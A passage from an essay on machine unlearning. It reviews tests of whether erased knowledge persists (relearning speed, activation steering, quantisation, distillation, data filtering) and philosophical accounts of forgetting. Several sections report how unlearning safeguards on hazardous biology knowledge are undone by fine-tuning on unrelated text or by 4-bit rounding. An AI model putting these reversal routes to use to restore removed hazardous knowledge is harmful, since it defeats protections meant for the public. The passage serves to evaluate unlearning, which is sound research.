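a name borrowed from the time people save when they relearn a list they can no longer recall. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a closely related ratio called the Anamnesis Index. It counts passes through the forget set until the model comes within a chosen margin of its original accuracy. A value near 1 suggests effective unlearning, and a value far below 1 suggests that information remains.

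Here is an invented example with four-choice questions about dogs:

| Model | Accuracy at start | After 30 steps | Steps to reach 90% | $T_U/T_R$ | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 25% | 70% | 200 | 1 | 0% |
| Unlearned model A | 25% | 90% | 30 | 0.15 | 85% |
| Unlearned model B | 25% | 71% | 190 | 0.95 | 5% |
| Unlearned model C | 25% | 40% | 400 | 2 | −100% |

Hidden knowledge of dogs is needed to explain only 20 of the 65 points that Model A gains in 30 steps. The reference model gains 45 points in the same time because it already knows about fur, wolves and lawns. Model B's small head start could easily be due to chance. Model C learns about dogs more slowly than a model that never saw one, so it satisfies the one-sided condition, but its state differs from that of a model that never learned the concept.

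Both directions occur in practice. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, gave unlearned models 20 examples of a forgotten class and 50 training updates. It then divided the change in how often they generated that class by the same change in a retrained reference. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model generated the class less often than the reference, whereas with celebrity faces every one recovered more than the reference. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses the delay before relearning as a measure of residual influence and aims to lengthen it. Extending that delay beyond the time the reference takes to learn would produce something like model C.

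### Steering the activations

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods of making an image classifier forget a class. They took a network trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled pictures, and fine-tuned it on ten classes. The class to forget was birds in one dataset and petrol pumps in another.

They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 or 40 features that were active mainly for the chosen class. Switching these features off in the original network lowered accuracy on the class by more than 80 points and barely affected the others. For each test picture, they then ran both the original and the unlearned network and changed the unlearned network's value for each of these features to

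$$\hat h_j = h_j^{\text{unl}} + \alpha\,(h_j^{\text{orig}} - h_j^{\text{unl}}).$$

The remaining layers of the unlearned network turned the result into a label. These are the percentages of correct labels for some of the methods after steering at layers 8, 9 and 10. Before steering, none of these networks got more than 9.5% right.

| Method | Birds | Petrol pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the pretrained network without the class | 95.7 / 99.6 / 99.4 | 43.4 / 84.8 / 99.0 |
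| Random labels | 100 / 100 / 100 | 4.3 / 82.8 / 99.8 |
| SCRUB | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 95.9 |
| L1-Sparse (pushes weights towards zero) | 97.6 / 99.1 / 99.4 | 84.7 / 91.2 / 96.9 |
| Bad Teacher (imitates an ignorant network on the forget set) | 0.5 / 0.6 / 0.0 | 2.9 / 7.4 / 1.2 |
| EU-K (resets layers) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Eight of the 12 methods exceeded 80% in at least one layer, and they were the same eight for both classes. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress a class rather than delete it.

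The first row complicates this conclusion. Retraining without the class is supposed to be the standard of success, yet steering the retrained network restored the class almost completely. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features the network inherited from pretraining. That is surely part of the answer, since ImageNet-21K contains many birds. As with the family's fifty photographs of the spaniel, the retrained network succeeds if the request covered only the bird photographs used in fine-tuning, and fails if it covered the concept of a bird. Restoration alone cannot distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show which data the information came from.

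Using the retrained network as the control removes most of the original finding. On birds, no method exceeds the retrained network by more than 4.3 points in any layer. On petrol pumps, only L1-Sparse and SalUn exceed it by more than about a point. The largest gap is 41 points, for L1-Sparse at layer 8.

The intervention also supplies much of the bird signal itself, because the values $h_j^{\text{orig}}$ come from the original network, which has just recognised the bird in the same picture. Jang and colleagues set $\alpha = 10$, so a feature with a value of 2 in the original network and 0.5 in the unlearned one rises to 15.5, far above its original value. A success therefore shows that the later layers can turn a strong bird signal into the label "bird", but not that the earlier layers still find birds in photographs. Jang and colleagues don't report a control that adds the same signal to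 pictures of ships. If the network then labelled the ships "bird", it would be responding to the signal alone.

The zero for EU-K is equally ambiguous. The method retrains a network's last layers from random weights and keeps the earlier ones. The earlier layers may still separate birds from other animals, even though the new layers never learned to label birds.

### Relearning without a single picture

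Training on labelled pictures has a similar drawback, because the pictures can teach the class from scratch. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, avoid this by training without pictures. They freeze the feature extractor and use the last layer to classify random vectors of its input size. The vectors it classifies most confidently keep their labels, while those it classifies least confidently get the label of the forgotten class. The researchers then train the last layer on both groups and test the network on real photographs.

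Their Relearning Score rewards recovery only if the other classes survive it. With $R_f$ for the gain in forget accuracy and $R_r$ for one minus any loss in retain accuracy,

$$RS = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}, \qquad \Delta RS = RS_{\text{unlearned}} - RS_{\text{retrained}}.$$

The table gives a small image classifier's average forget accuracy, in percent, after relearning. The difference from the retrained control matters most, because the control also recovers substantially. The last column uses an older method that rebuilds the forgotten class's weights from five real photographs. Before relearning, no method averaged more than 13%.

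| Network | CIFAR-10, random vectors | Tiny-ImageNet, random vectors | Tiny-ImageNet, five photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 32.7 | 39.4 | 4.2 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 | 35.8 | 59.2 |
| SalUn | 80.9 | 22.8 | 57.8 |
| Random labels | 71.6 | 49.6 | 59.2 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2 | 44.2 | 86.2 |

Surprisingly, a network can learn to recognise a class from random vectors without ever seeing an example. This probably works because pictures of the class fit the known classes poorly, which may also have helped the linear probes on CIFAR-100. The network classifies unfamiliar pictures with low confidence, as it does the vectors that were given the new label, so the label would mean something like "none of the above". Dehghani and colleagues found that the network had unusually low confidence on real pictures of the forgotten class. If this explanation is right, the network should also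 give the label to photographs of any unfamiliar object, which would be easy to check.

On CIFAR-10, Bad Teacher clearly retains more than the control and SCRUB does not. On Tiny-ImageNet with random vectors, eight of the ten methods tested recovered less than the control on average. Dehghani and colleagues still list a positive $\Delta RS$ for all ten methods because they report the highest value among ten classes. They reasonably present this as a worst-case diagnostic, but the largest of ten noisy differences will usually be above zero.

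With five photographs, the result on Tiny-ImageNet reversed. All ten methods recovered between 37.0% and 86.2%, far more than the control, which agrees with the linear-probe results of Gao and colleagues on the same dataset. A network can therefore match the reference under one intervention and fail badly under another. The ranking of methods also differs between studies. Bad Teacher recovered to 96.2% here, although it resisted steering almost completely. SCRUB matched the control here, but in the steering study birds were fully restored. The two studies used different kinds of network, so the tests may not be the only cause.

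### Training on related and unrelated data

*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 unlearning methods to Qwen2.5-VL-3B to remove its ability to name three celebrities, then trained the unlearned models further on photographs of the same people. For most methods, the models could name the celebrities again, whether asked the original question or a reworded one. Training on only 1% of the forget set, about a dozen photographs or four per person, reduced the forgetting achieved by SLUG, which updates a selected part of the network, by more than 80%. MMUnlearner was the most resistant. Its forgetting on the original question declined clearly only after training on half of the forget set, and on reworded questions only after training on three quarters.

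Each training example paired a face with the answer the original model gave before unlearning. A model that had never learned the three people would also learn their names from these examples. The main results don't include such a model as a control, so they don't show how much of the recovery is relearning and how much is new learning. An easier control would be to train the original model on the same number of photographs of three people it cannot name. If it learned their names as quickly as the unlearned models recovered the celebrities' names, the speed of recovery would not be evidence of stored knowledge.

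Lin and colleagues also trained the unlearned models on up to 1,000 pictures from PACS, a collection without any of the celebrities, and the names did not return. Forgetting scores improved, but the models also became much worse at naming the people they should remember, so the extra training had probably damaged naming in general.

Recovery after training on unrelated data is stronger evidence that a concept was still in the model than recovery after training on related data, because unrelated data cannot teach the concept. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of recovery in language models. It studied circuit breaking, which trains small added modules to push the activations for hazardous biology away from their original directions. Circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge well, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the effect.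 The information must still have been in the model, since Wikipedia text could hardly have taught so much specialised virology so fast.

### Fewer digits for each weight

Reducing numerical precision adds no data at all. Developers often compress a model before release by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values, a step called quantisation. *QUAIL* (2026) explains how this can reverse unlearning. If the weights run from $w_{\min}$ to $w_{\max}$ and each gets $N$ bits, neighbouring values are

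$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

apart. Suppose the weights run from −0.16 to 0.16 and unlearning moves each by 0.001. With 4 bits the allowed values are 0.02 apart, so a weight has only about a 5% chance of crossing a rounding boundary. The other 95% round to the same values as before unlearning, and the compressed model is nearly the compressed original. With 8 bits the gap is 0.00125, and about 80% of the changes survive.

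The results vary by method. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that knowledge returned after 4-bit rounding with every gradient-based method it tested, though the recovery gaps were small (0.06 to 0.07). *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tests its own method on news articles and books that the model was meant to forget. After 4-bit rounding, the score for knowledge of the articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, while that for the books fell by 5.4 points. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery after rounding to 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

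If rounding the weights doesn't bring the concept back, that is weak evidence of erasure, because any sufficiently large change to the weights survives rounding. *Forgetting That Sticks* concentrates its updates in a few weights and sets a minimum size for each, which guarantees that they survive. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) makes unlearning robust to rounding by changing only about 0.1% of the weights. Either model could still hold the information in a form that further training would restore. Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to bring Yi-6B's forget accuracy to zero, and neither 4-bit rounding nor several kinds of prompt recovered the material. Yet in their main experiments with single deletion requests, relearning restored most of what the model had lost.

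### The same answers from different weights

In all these experiments, the unlearned model and the control also gave different answers before the intervention, so a careful behavioural test might have distinguished them. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) removed that difference in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens (words or word-pieces) of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the target to forget. A second model with the same architecture saw only the English, and served as the retrained reference. They then trained two "students" to copy this English-only model. One student was the bilingual model itself, and the other was a fresh network with random weights. For both English and Korean text, training minimised

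$$\mathrm{KL}(p_R \,\Vert\, p_S) = \sum_v p_R(v \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_R(v \mid x)}{p_S(v \mid x)},$$

where $p_R$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the reference and the student give to each next token $v$. This is zero only when the two agree completely, and it fell close to zero for both students. The bilingual model now responded to Korean almost exactly like a model that had never read any.

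Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. They repeated this at several learning rates and judged each model by its strongest recovery at every point in training. The formerly bilingual student relearned Korean much faster than the English-only reference, while the fresh student learned it at about the same speed as the reference. A second experiment, in which models kept addition and subtraction but lost multiplication and division, gave the same result.

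Both students had copied the same teacher's answers, so the difference must come from the weights they started with. The bilingual model still contained information about Korean that no longer affected its answers on the text used for matching. This is about as close as an experiment can come to two models that behave the same but differ internally.

The bilingual model had read twice as much text as the reference, so it might learn any new language faster. Training all three models on a third language would test that. The arithmetic experiment is already evidence against this explanation, because its reference trained for as many steps as the original model, with extra English in place of multiplication and division. Models that agree on the matching text may still answer unusual prompts differently, and those differences could have revealed the leftover Korean without any training.

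The fresh student does better because it learns only from the teacher's outputs, so features that never influence those outputs cannot reach it. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning first, then trained a new network on the unlearned model's outputs. For the unlearning step they used gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to be maximally uncertain on the forget set. All the students resisted relearning better than their teachers, and some came close to the reference.

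The copy can only be as good as its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, while the MaxEnt teacher had 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's copy was also less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt teacher's.

Training a new network is expensive, so they developed a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights $\theta$ and then repairs the model by having it copy its own earlier outputs:

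$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ its scale. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the network starts afresh. More damage made relearning slower but repair more costly. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the reference's resistance to relearning with 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining.

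The advantage was less clear on Gemma-2-2B, a larger pretrained model, where the target was hazardous knowledge from WMDP. UNDO slowed relearning, but accuracy on MMLU fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods struck a similar balance between resisting relearning and keeping accuracy. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair, since the text they used for it equalled only 0.015% of the original training corpus.

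### Models that never read the material

O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about hazardous biology before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining collection. The filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

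The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Training on Wikipedia text did not change their biology scores. If relearning speed measures how much a model has retained, the filtered models had retained very little of the subject.

Yet circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores than filtering on multiple-choice questions. A ranking based only on behaviour would therefore have put it ahead, even though Wikipedia text undid its effect. The filtered models could also answer from a passage they were given, as one would expect of a reader new to the subject.

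O'Brien and colleagues also show how a recovery test can produce a false alarm. Optimised changes to the activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but did not work when the models had to judge each answer separately. They suspect that the changes brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Choosing the longest option, for example, gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. In another experiment, they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, and the scores often went up. This training added no true facts, so a tester without this control could mistake a similar rise for returning knowledge.

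### How good a standard is the retrained reference?

Most of these judgements depend on a model that never learned the target, and for a large model such a reference usually costs too much to train. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, propose a way to approximate it from checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. They take a checkpoint $\theta_0$ from before the model met the forget set, train it on that set to get $\theta_1$, and subtract the change from the final model $\theta_D$:

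$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_D - \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0).$$

The compute required depends on the size of the forget set. Checkpoints from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier in training can still work. An early checkpoint could also be a rough control in a relearning test, although it lacks everything else the model learned later.

Even with unlimited computing power, there would be no single reference to compare with, because retrained models can guess differently about facts they weren't trained on. Rezaei and colleagues score unlearned models on TOFU partly by how often GPT-4o judges their answer closer to a retrained model's than to the true answer or other wrong ones. If asked for an unknown author's genre, one retrained model might guess romance and another, retrained from a different random start, might guess crime. The second would lose marks when scored against the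 first, even though it wasn't trained on the author either, so its score would be a fairer ceiling than 100%.

The order of training creates a further difficulty. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, consider methods that use only gradients from the forget set, such as gradient ascent and NPO. They first analyse a linear model that learns two datasets in either order and then unlearns by gradient ascent. Each step adds $\tfrac{2\eta}{k}X^\top(X\theta - y)$ to the weights, where $X$ and $y$ are the $k$ forget-set examples and $\eta$ is the step size. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels $y$, and the difference between the two models after $t$ steps is

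$$\Delta\theta_t = \Big(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\Big)^t \Delta\theta_0.$$

Any difference that affects predictions on the forget set therefore grows exponentially. If each step enlarges it by 10%, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Two models that have moved this far apart cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

They then fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets in four different orders and unlearned one of the datasets, a collection of refusals. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the average log-probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 when that dataset had come first in training, but by only 2.9 when it had come last. Unlearning was slowest for the most recent material in all but one combination of model and method. The order also affected whether unlearning one wording of a harmful answer suppressed another, which happened in two of the six orders tested.

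The argument assumes that both unlearned models should match the same retrained model. If training order matters, the natural reference for each is a model retrained in the same order without the forget set, and the two references would also differ. The theorem still applies to long runs, because the unlearned models keep moving apart while their references stay fixed. It is less decisive for short runs, because Yu and colleagues show that the language models diverge within a few steps, but not how far each ends up from its own reference. Their result also doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, as many common methods do. The safest reading is that a developer who knows only the final weights and the forget set cannot guarantee that unlearning will match retraining.

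The hardest problem in removing a concept is that the remaining training data can still teach it. In tests by Dehghani and colleagues, a network that never saw a labelled example of a class still reached 33% to 47% on average. If "dog" can be largely reconstructed from wolves, cats and novels, a reference model retrained without the deleted data will also reconstruct it quickly. An unlearned model that matches this reference has then lost the influence of the deleted data, but the concept can still be recovered.

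The retrained reference is therefore more useful as a control than as a goal, and a control doesn't have to be perfect. Developers could train several small references, with different random starts and data orders, to measure how much learning speed varies among models that were never trained on the concept. If an unlearned model picked up the concept much faster than any of them, that would be hard to explain without retained information. For models too large to retrain, developers can add invented people or facts late in training, unlearn some of them, and compare how fast the model relearns those with how fast it learns invented ones that were never in its training data.

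## Is forgetting a matter of behaviour or of stored information?

In the output-matching experiment by Lee and colleagues, a bilingual model came to respond to Korean almost exactly like a model that had never read any, but then relearned it much faster than that model learned it. People can accept every measurement in the experiment and still disagree about whether the bilingual model had forgotten Korean and relearned it quickly, or had kept its Korean all along. Philosophers debated a similar question about pain and intelligence in the twentieth century, and many of their arguments also apply here.

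### Three views called behaviourist

On an operational view, forgetting is passing a certain test. A model has forgotten "dog" if it reveals nothing on a given list of probes. Tan and colleagues' definition covers every probe variant, but any benchmark that applies it uses a limited list. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, discusses this kind of definition using the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. If intelligence just means passing, the test cannot be wrong, so it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some irrelevant reason. In the same way, a model that passed a test of 40 questions would have forgotten dogs even if it named one when asked a 41st.

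The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held a more flexible view, treating knowing as a disposition, like the solubility of sugar that nobody has put in water (*The Concept of Mind*, 1949). A man who would ordinarily cope with most everyday tasks in French still knows French while he is asleep, drunk or in a panic. For Ryle, "know" is a capacity verb, meaning that a person can get things right. In the sense of remembering that he considers by far the most important, to remember something is to have learned it and not forgotten it, and he sees no need for a theory of memory traces to explain this. On this view, a model forgets dogs when it loses the ability to get things right about them.

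That ability covers many kinds of performance, and it is hard to say which are essential. Longworth (2025), in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, asks what factual knowledge, if it is a capacity at all, most fundamentally enables. The question matters for a VLM that avoids the word "dog" only when the picture shows a dog. The model has to recognise dogs to do this, so a Rylean could count the avoidance itself as an exercise of the knowledge.

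"Behaviourism" can also mean a rule of method. According to Ryle, it began as the view that psychologists should base their theories on observations that other people could repeat and check, which excluded introspection. Some early behaviourists were unsure whether the inner life was a myth or merely unsuitable for science. The rule doesn't define any mental state, and it gives no special status to a network's outputs, because anyone with a copy of the weights can also repeat and check measurements of its activations. Customers of a closed model can observe only its answers, which limits their evidence but doesn't affect what unlearning did to the model.

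### People who never show pain

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, argues against the theory that talk about the mind can be translated into talk about actual and possible behaviour. He begins with polio. After researchers found the virus that causes it, doctors concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. They could also have found the disease in someone with none of the textbook symptoms. "Polio" had meant whatever normally caused the symptoms, so the symptoms were never the disease. Putnam thinks pain is related to wincing and groaning in the same way.

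He then imagines "super-spartans", who suppress every wince and scream for ideological reasons but still report their pain in calm, pleasant voices. Their successors, the "super-super-spartans", also feel pain, but they do not report it and pretend not to know what it is. If this story contains no hidden contradiction, then the fact that someone is in pain does not by itself imply anything about their behaviour.

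By the same reasoning, even if no probe reveals a concept, the model may not have lost it. Something else may be preventing the knowledge from having its usual effects. This argument shows only that a model could retain a concept in this way, so we would need separate evidence that a particular model does.

Pain is also an easier case for Putnam than knowledge. A person can have a pain and do nothing about it, while knowing what dogs look like seems much closer to being able to do something, such as pick out dogs. The super-spartans still have the ability to show pain, since Putnam imagines one who converts to our customs and starts to show it normally. A behaviourist could therefore appeal to what people would do if their beliefs changed, instead of what they actually do. For a VLM told not to identify dogs, the corresponding change is to delete the instruction.

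Putnam accepts that nobody could tell a super-super-spartan from someone who feels no pain by behaviour alone, but he argues that brain activity could reveal the difference. He imagines that human brains emit "V-waves", which a fairly simple scheme decodes into people's unspoken thoughts. If the same scheme turned the super-super-spartans' waves into coherent English about unbearable pain, chance could not explain the result. An electrical spike that accompanies pain in ordinary people would be much weaker evidence, because a spike could have almost any cause.

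His contrast is useful for comparing read-outs of a neural network. A single accuracy score from a linear probe is more like the spike, since many things can raise it. When a logit lens reveals the secret word "ship" without having been set up to look for it, the result is closer to a decoded wave. The decoder's simplicity also matters, because an elaborate decoder could add the content itself, as an image generator can when it fills in missing details.

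Putnam accepts that later evidence could cast doubt on what was decoded from brain waves. In his example, further waves from the same brains decode into boasts about having faked the first ones. A similar doubt applies to a read-out that researchers checked on ordinary models, because unlearning may have changed the format the read-out relies on.

### A machine with the right answers and no understanding

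Block improves the behaviourist account of intelligence before attacking it. He argues that intelligence doesn't require a disposition to reply sensibly, because an intelligent machine might believe it was better off seeming stupid. He therefore replaces "disposition" with "capacity", since someone who perfectly feigns stupidity still has the capacity to reply sensibly. By this standard, a model that merely follows an instruction to avoid the topic of dogs has not lost its capacity to identify them.

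Next he describes a machine that has the capacity but, in his view, no intelligence. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation between two parties in which one party's replies are always sensible. Each time the user types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The list would contain roughly $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block argues that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism. The processing need not be like ours, so Martians who thought by quite different means could still be intelligent.

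Suppose that the listed conversations are all about dogs. The machine could answer any question about dogs, so by every behavioural test it has not forgotten them, yet on Block's view it never understood anything about them. This is a problem for the behavioural definition, but it doesn't support the internal one either, because the machine's tapes are full of information about dogs. Block's argument shows that it matters how a system produces its answers, which is a different question from whether the system contains the information.

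A counterexample to the behaviourist definition of forgetting needs the reverse arrangement, in which a system keeps the information but behaves as if it never had it. Suppose a VLM that recognises dogs is left intact, but its users are connected instead to a huge table of the answers that a retrained reference model would give. For an hour at a time, the system behaves exactly like one that never learned about dogs. It seems wrong to say that the VLM has forgotten them. But the VLM now plays no part in producing the answers, so a behaviourist can reply that the system as a whole is ignorant, even though one disconnected part is not. This reply does not work for the formerly bilingual model, because the same weights that produced its ignorant answers also gave it the head start in Korean.

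In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami disputes Block's reading of the example, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. The parallel claim about forgetting would be that sufficiently varied questioning always exposes a model that has kept the concept. The Korean experiment does not settle whether this is true of actual models, because nobody tried to tell the matched models apart with unusual prompts.

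### Packed glass

A better behavioural answer to the obedient model comes from work on dispositions. On the simplest account, an object is disposed to break when struck if striking it would break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) lists Ryle among those who accepted this account and sets out several kinds of counterexample. The best known is a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. It would not break if struck, yet it seems as fragile as ever; the packing masks the disposition without removing it.

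Removing a disposition takes a change to the object. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, mentions glass-blowers who anneal a new joint, a heat treatment that makes it less fragile. Other counterexamples involve an object that changes at the critical moment, or one that only appears to show the disposition. All of these have counterparts in unlearning:

| Case | Philosophers' example | Counterpart in a model |
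|---|---|---|
| Mask | Packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking | An instruction forbids the word "dog" |
| Reverse-cycle fink | A device makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it | A router detects a dog and switches to unlearned weights |
| Mimicker | Someone who hates the sound of struck styrofoam tears the dish apart | An ignorant model repeats an answer that the prompt contains |
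| Removal | Annealing makes a joint less fragile | Training destroys what the model needs to recognise dogs |

A model instructed to avoid a concept still knows it, just as a packed glass is still fragile. To support this, we need only claim that the model would say "dog" without the instruction. That is a claim about behaviour and requires none about activations or stored features. Someone can therefore deny that avoidance is forgetting without adopting an internal definition of forgetting.

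According to the encyclopedia, Choi and Gundersen reject the usual description of the glass. They hold that a packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. On this view, the VLM is not disposed to say "dog" when asked under the instruction, but it is disposed to say it when asked without the instruction. Both sides accept these facts, so they disagree only about which disposition the word "know" refers to. Ryle's example of the drunk man suggests it is the second, since we say he knows French because of how he would cope when sober.

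Lewis revised the simple account by adding an internal condition. Roughly, an object has the disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, given the stimulus and enough time, would join with the stimulus in causing the result. For the wire, this might be its free electrons. For the VLM, it would be something about the weights that, together with a photograph of a spaniel, would cause the answer "dog". This moves only slightly towards the internal definition, because nobody has to be able to find the property, and traces that could never contribute to an answer don't count.

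Trained suppression is harder to classify than an instruction not to answer, because training changes the model itself rather than its input. Philosophers disagree about whether an object's own properties can mask its dispositions, that is, stop them from showing without removing them. If they can, a model trained to refuse may still know the answer; if they can't, the model has lost the disposition to give it, even though that disposition might be easy to restore. The issue often doesn't arise, because many of these models answer when the question is reworded as multiple-choice. It matters when no prompt can get the model to answer.

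### Which circumstances count

The verdict then depends on the circumstances under which the model would have to answer. Let $C$ be a range of circumstances, $A_M(c)$ the accuracy of model $M$ in circumstances $c$, and $R$ a model that never learned the target. On a dispositional definition, $M$ retains the target relative to $C$ if

$$A_M(c) > A_R(c) \quad \text{for some } c \in C.$$

Widening the range can turn "forgotten" into "retained", but never the other way round. Here are three idealised models, where the instructed one always obeys and no prompt distinguishes the bilingual one from its reference:

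| Circumstances allowed | Told to avoid "dog" | Refuses open questions about dogs, answers multiple-choice ones | Formerly bilingual, tested on Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original open question, instructions unchanged | Forgotten | Forgotten | Forgotten |
| Any wording, instructions unchanged | Forgotten | Retained | Forgotten |
| Any wording and any instructions | Retained | Retained | Forgotten |
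| Brief further training as well | Retained | Retained | Retained |

With the last row, the dispositional definition becomes the causal version of the internal one, under which information is gone only if no small change to the network restores the target. A linear probe also fits this description, because fitting a new last layer alters the network, and the new layer's accuracy is a measure of the altered network's behaviour. A tester who can read a trace from the activations, such as the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found, could in principle connect the read-out to the output and obtain an answer. As the range widens, the two definitions therefore classify more models in the same way.

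Ryle would probably stop before the last row. In *The Concept of Mind*, he distinguishes a man who can swim because he has learned and not forgotten from one who "can swim" only because he is able to learn. A model that needs 30 training steps before it can name a dog looks more like the second man. Ryle also describes an intermediate case, someone who has understood the instructions but still has to practise. The formerly bilingual model may belong there, since it can't use Korean as it is but doesn't start from nothing.

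Including altered weights in the behavioural definition also creates a problem. Block grants, in discussing tests of unlimited length, that people may have an unlimited capacity that his machine lacks, if one ignores boredom, death and limits on memory. But he points out that stating this idealisation means distinguishing among mental mechanisms, which a behaviourist has no right to do. Similarly, a behaviourist about forgetting who allows "small changes to the weights that don't teach the model about dogs" cannot specify those changes by describing answers alone. The wide behavioural definition may agree with the internal one in every case, but only by including facts about the network's interior.

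The agreement also depends on how much training is allowed. A concept that is still missing after ten training steps may be fully restored after a hundred. With unlimited training, the comparison model learns about dogs too, so training no longer reveals any difference between the models. The meaning of "forget" doesn't determine where to set the limit.

### When people cannot retrieve something

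Theories of human memory offer less guidance than one might expect. Frise observes in *Forgetting* (2018) that although forgetting seems essentially connected to remembering, philosophers and psychologists have made little effort to work out its nature. Psychologists have, however, long distinguished what memory holds from what a person can retrieve.

Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone drew that distinction in a 1966 experiment. High-school students studied lists of up to 48 words arranged under category names, then wrote down as many words as they could. Students who saw the category names again during recall remembered more words than those who did not, and the advantage grew with the length of the list. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the missing words were available in memory but not accessible without the cue. A category name also makes guessing easier, so a cleaner comparison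 would include people who had seen the names but never the list.

In everyday language, "forgotten" usually means inaccessible. Someone who says "I've forgotten her name" is not wrong just because the name comes back later. If people can forget what their memory still holds, the internal definition is too strict as an account of the ordinary word, and a model that no longer answers any ordinary question about dogs has arguably forgotten them. The experiment also favours a dispositional reading of "available", because Tulving and Pearlstone inferred that the words were in memory from what people recalled under better conditions, not by examining memory directly.

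People who forget a name can't produce it when they try. A guest who tactfully avoids mentioning the host's former husband hasn't forgotten him, even if they never bring him up. The difference is whether the ability to recall remains, not whether the result is deliberate. In *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting* (2018), Bernecker argues that forgetting is sometimes under our control, and that we can then deserve praise or blame for it. An instruction could therefore lead to real forgetting rather than mere compliance.

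Experiments on directed forgetting test this in people. In one common version, participants study a list of words, are unexpectedly told to forget it, study a second list, and then try to recall both. They recall fewer words from the first list than people who were told to remember it. In a study published in 1999, Colin MacLeod checked whether people were holding words back to please the experimenter. He offered them money for each extra word they could recall from the material they had been told to forget, but they could produce hardly any more. Yet in this version of the experiment, people told to forget the first list usually recognise its words about as well as people told to remember it. The instruction seems to make the words harder to retrieve without erasing them.

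This is a poor analogy for telling a VLM to forget dogs. The human participants kept learning after they heard the instruction, and their brains kept changing, so the instruction could affect what they were able to recall later. A frozen network doesn't change in this way. The equivalent of MacLeod's offer is a new prompt that lifts the ban, and a model that was only following the ban should be able to use the concept again immediately.

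Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first experimental study of memory in 1885, provided the best human evidence that something can remain when recall fails. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and measured how much less time he needed to learn them again. He saved about 58% of the original time after 20 minutes, a third after a day, and still about a fifth after a month. He could use his own first attempt as the baseline because the syllables were arbitrary, so a new list would have taken about as long. There is no such baseline for a concept such as "dog", because a model can partly work it out from wolves and cats.

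Savings support the internal side's claim that some information remains stored more than its claim that the material has not been forgotten. Ebbinghaus had kept something of his lists after a month, but most people would still say he had forgotten them. By that usage, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean but retained a trace of it.

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher give a different argument for traces in their 1966 article "Remembering", based on where a restored ability comes from. They describe a man who sees a car accident and later loses all memory of it from a blow to the head. A hypnotist who knows nothing about him then persuades an audience, including him, that they were in an accident, and by coincidence every detail matches the one he saw. The man can now describe the accident correctly, but he still doesn't remember it, because what he saw plays no part in what he now says. Martin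 and Deutscher conclude that remembering requires a trace that connects the past experience to the present account.

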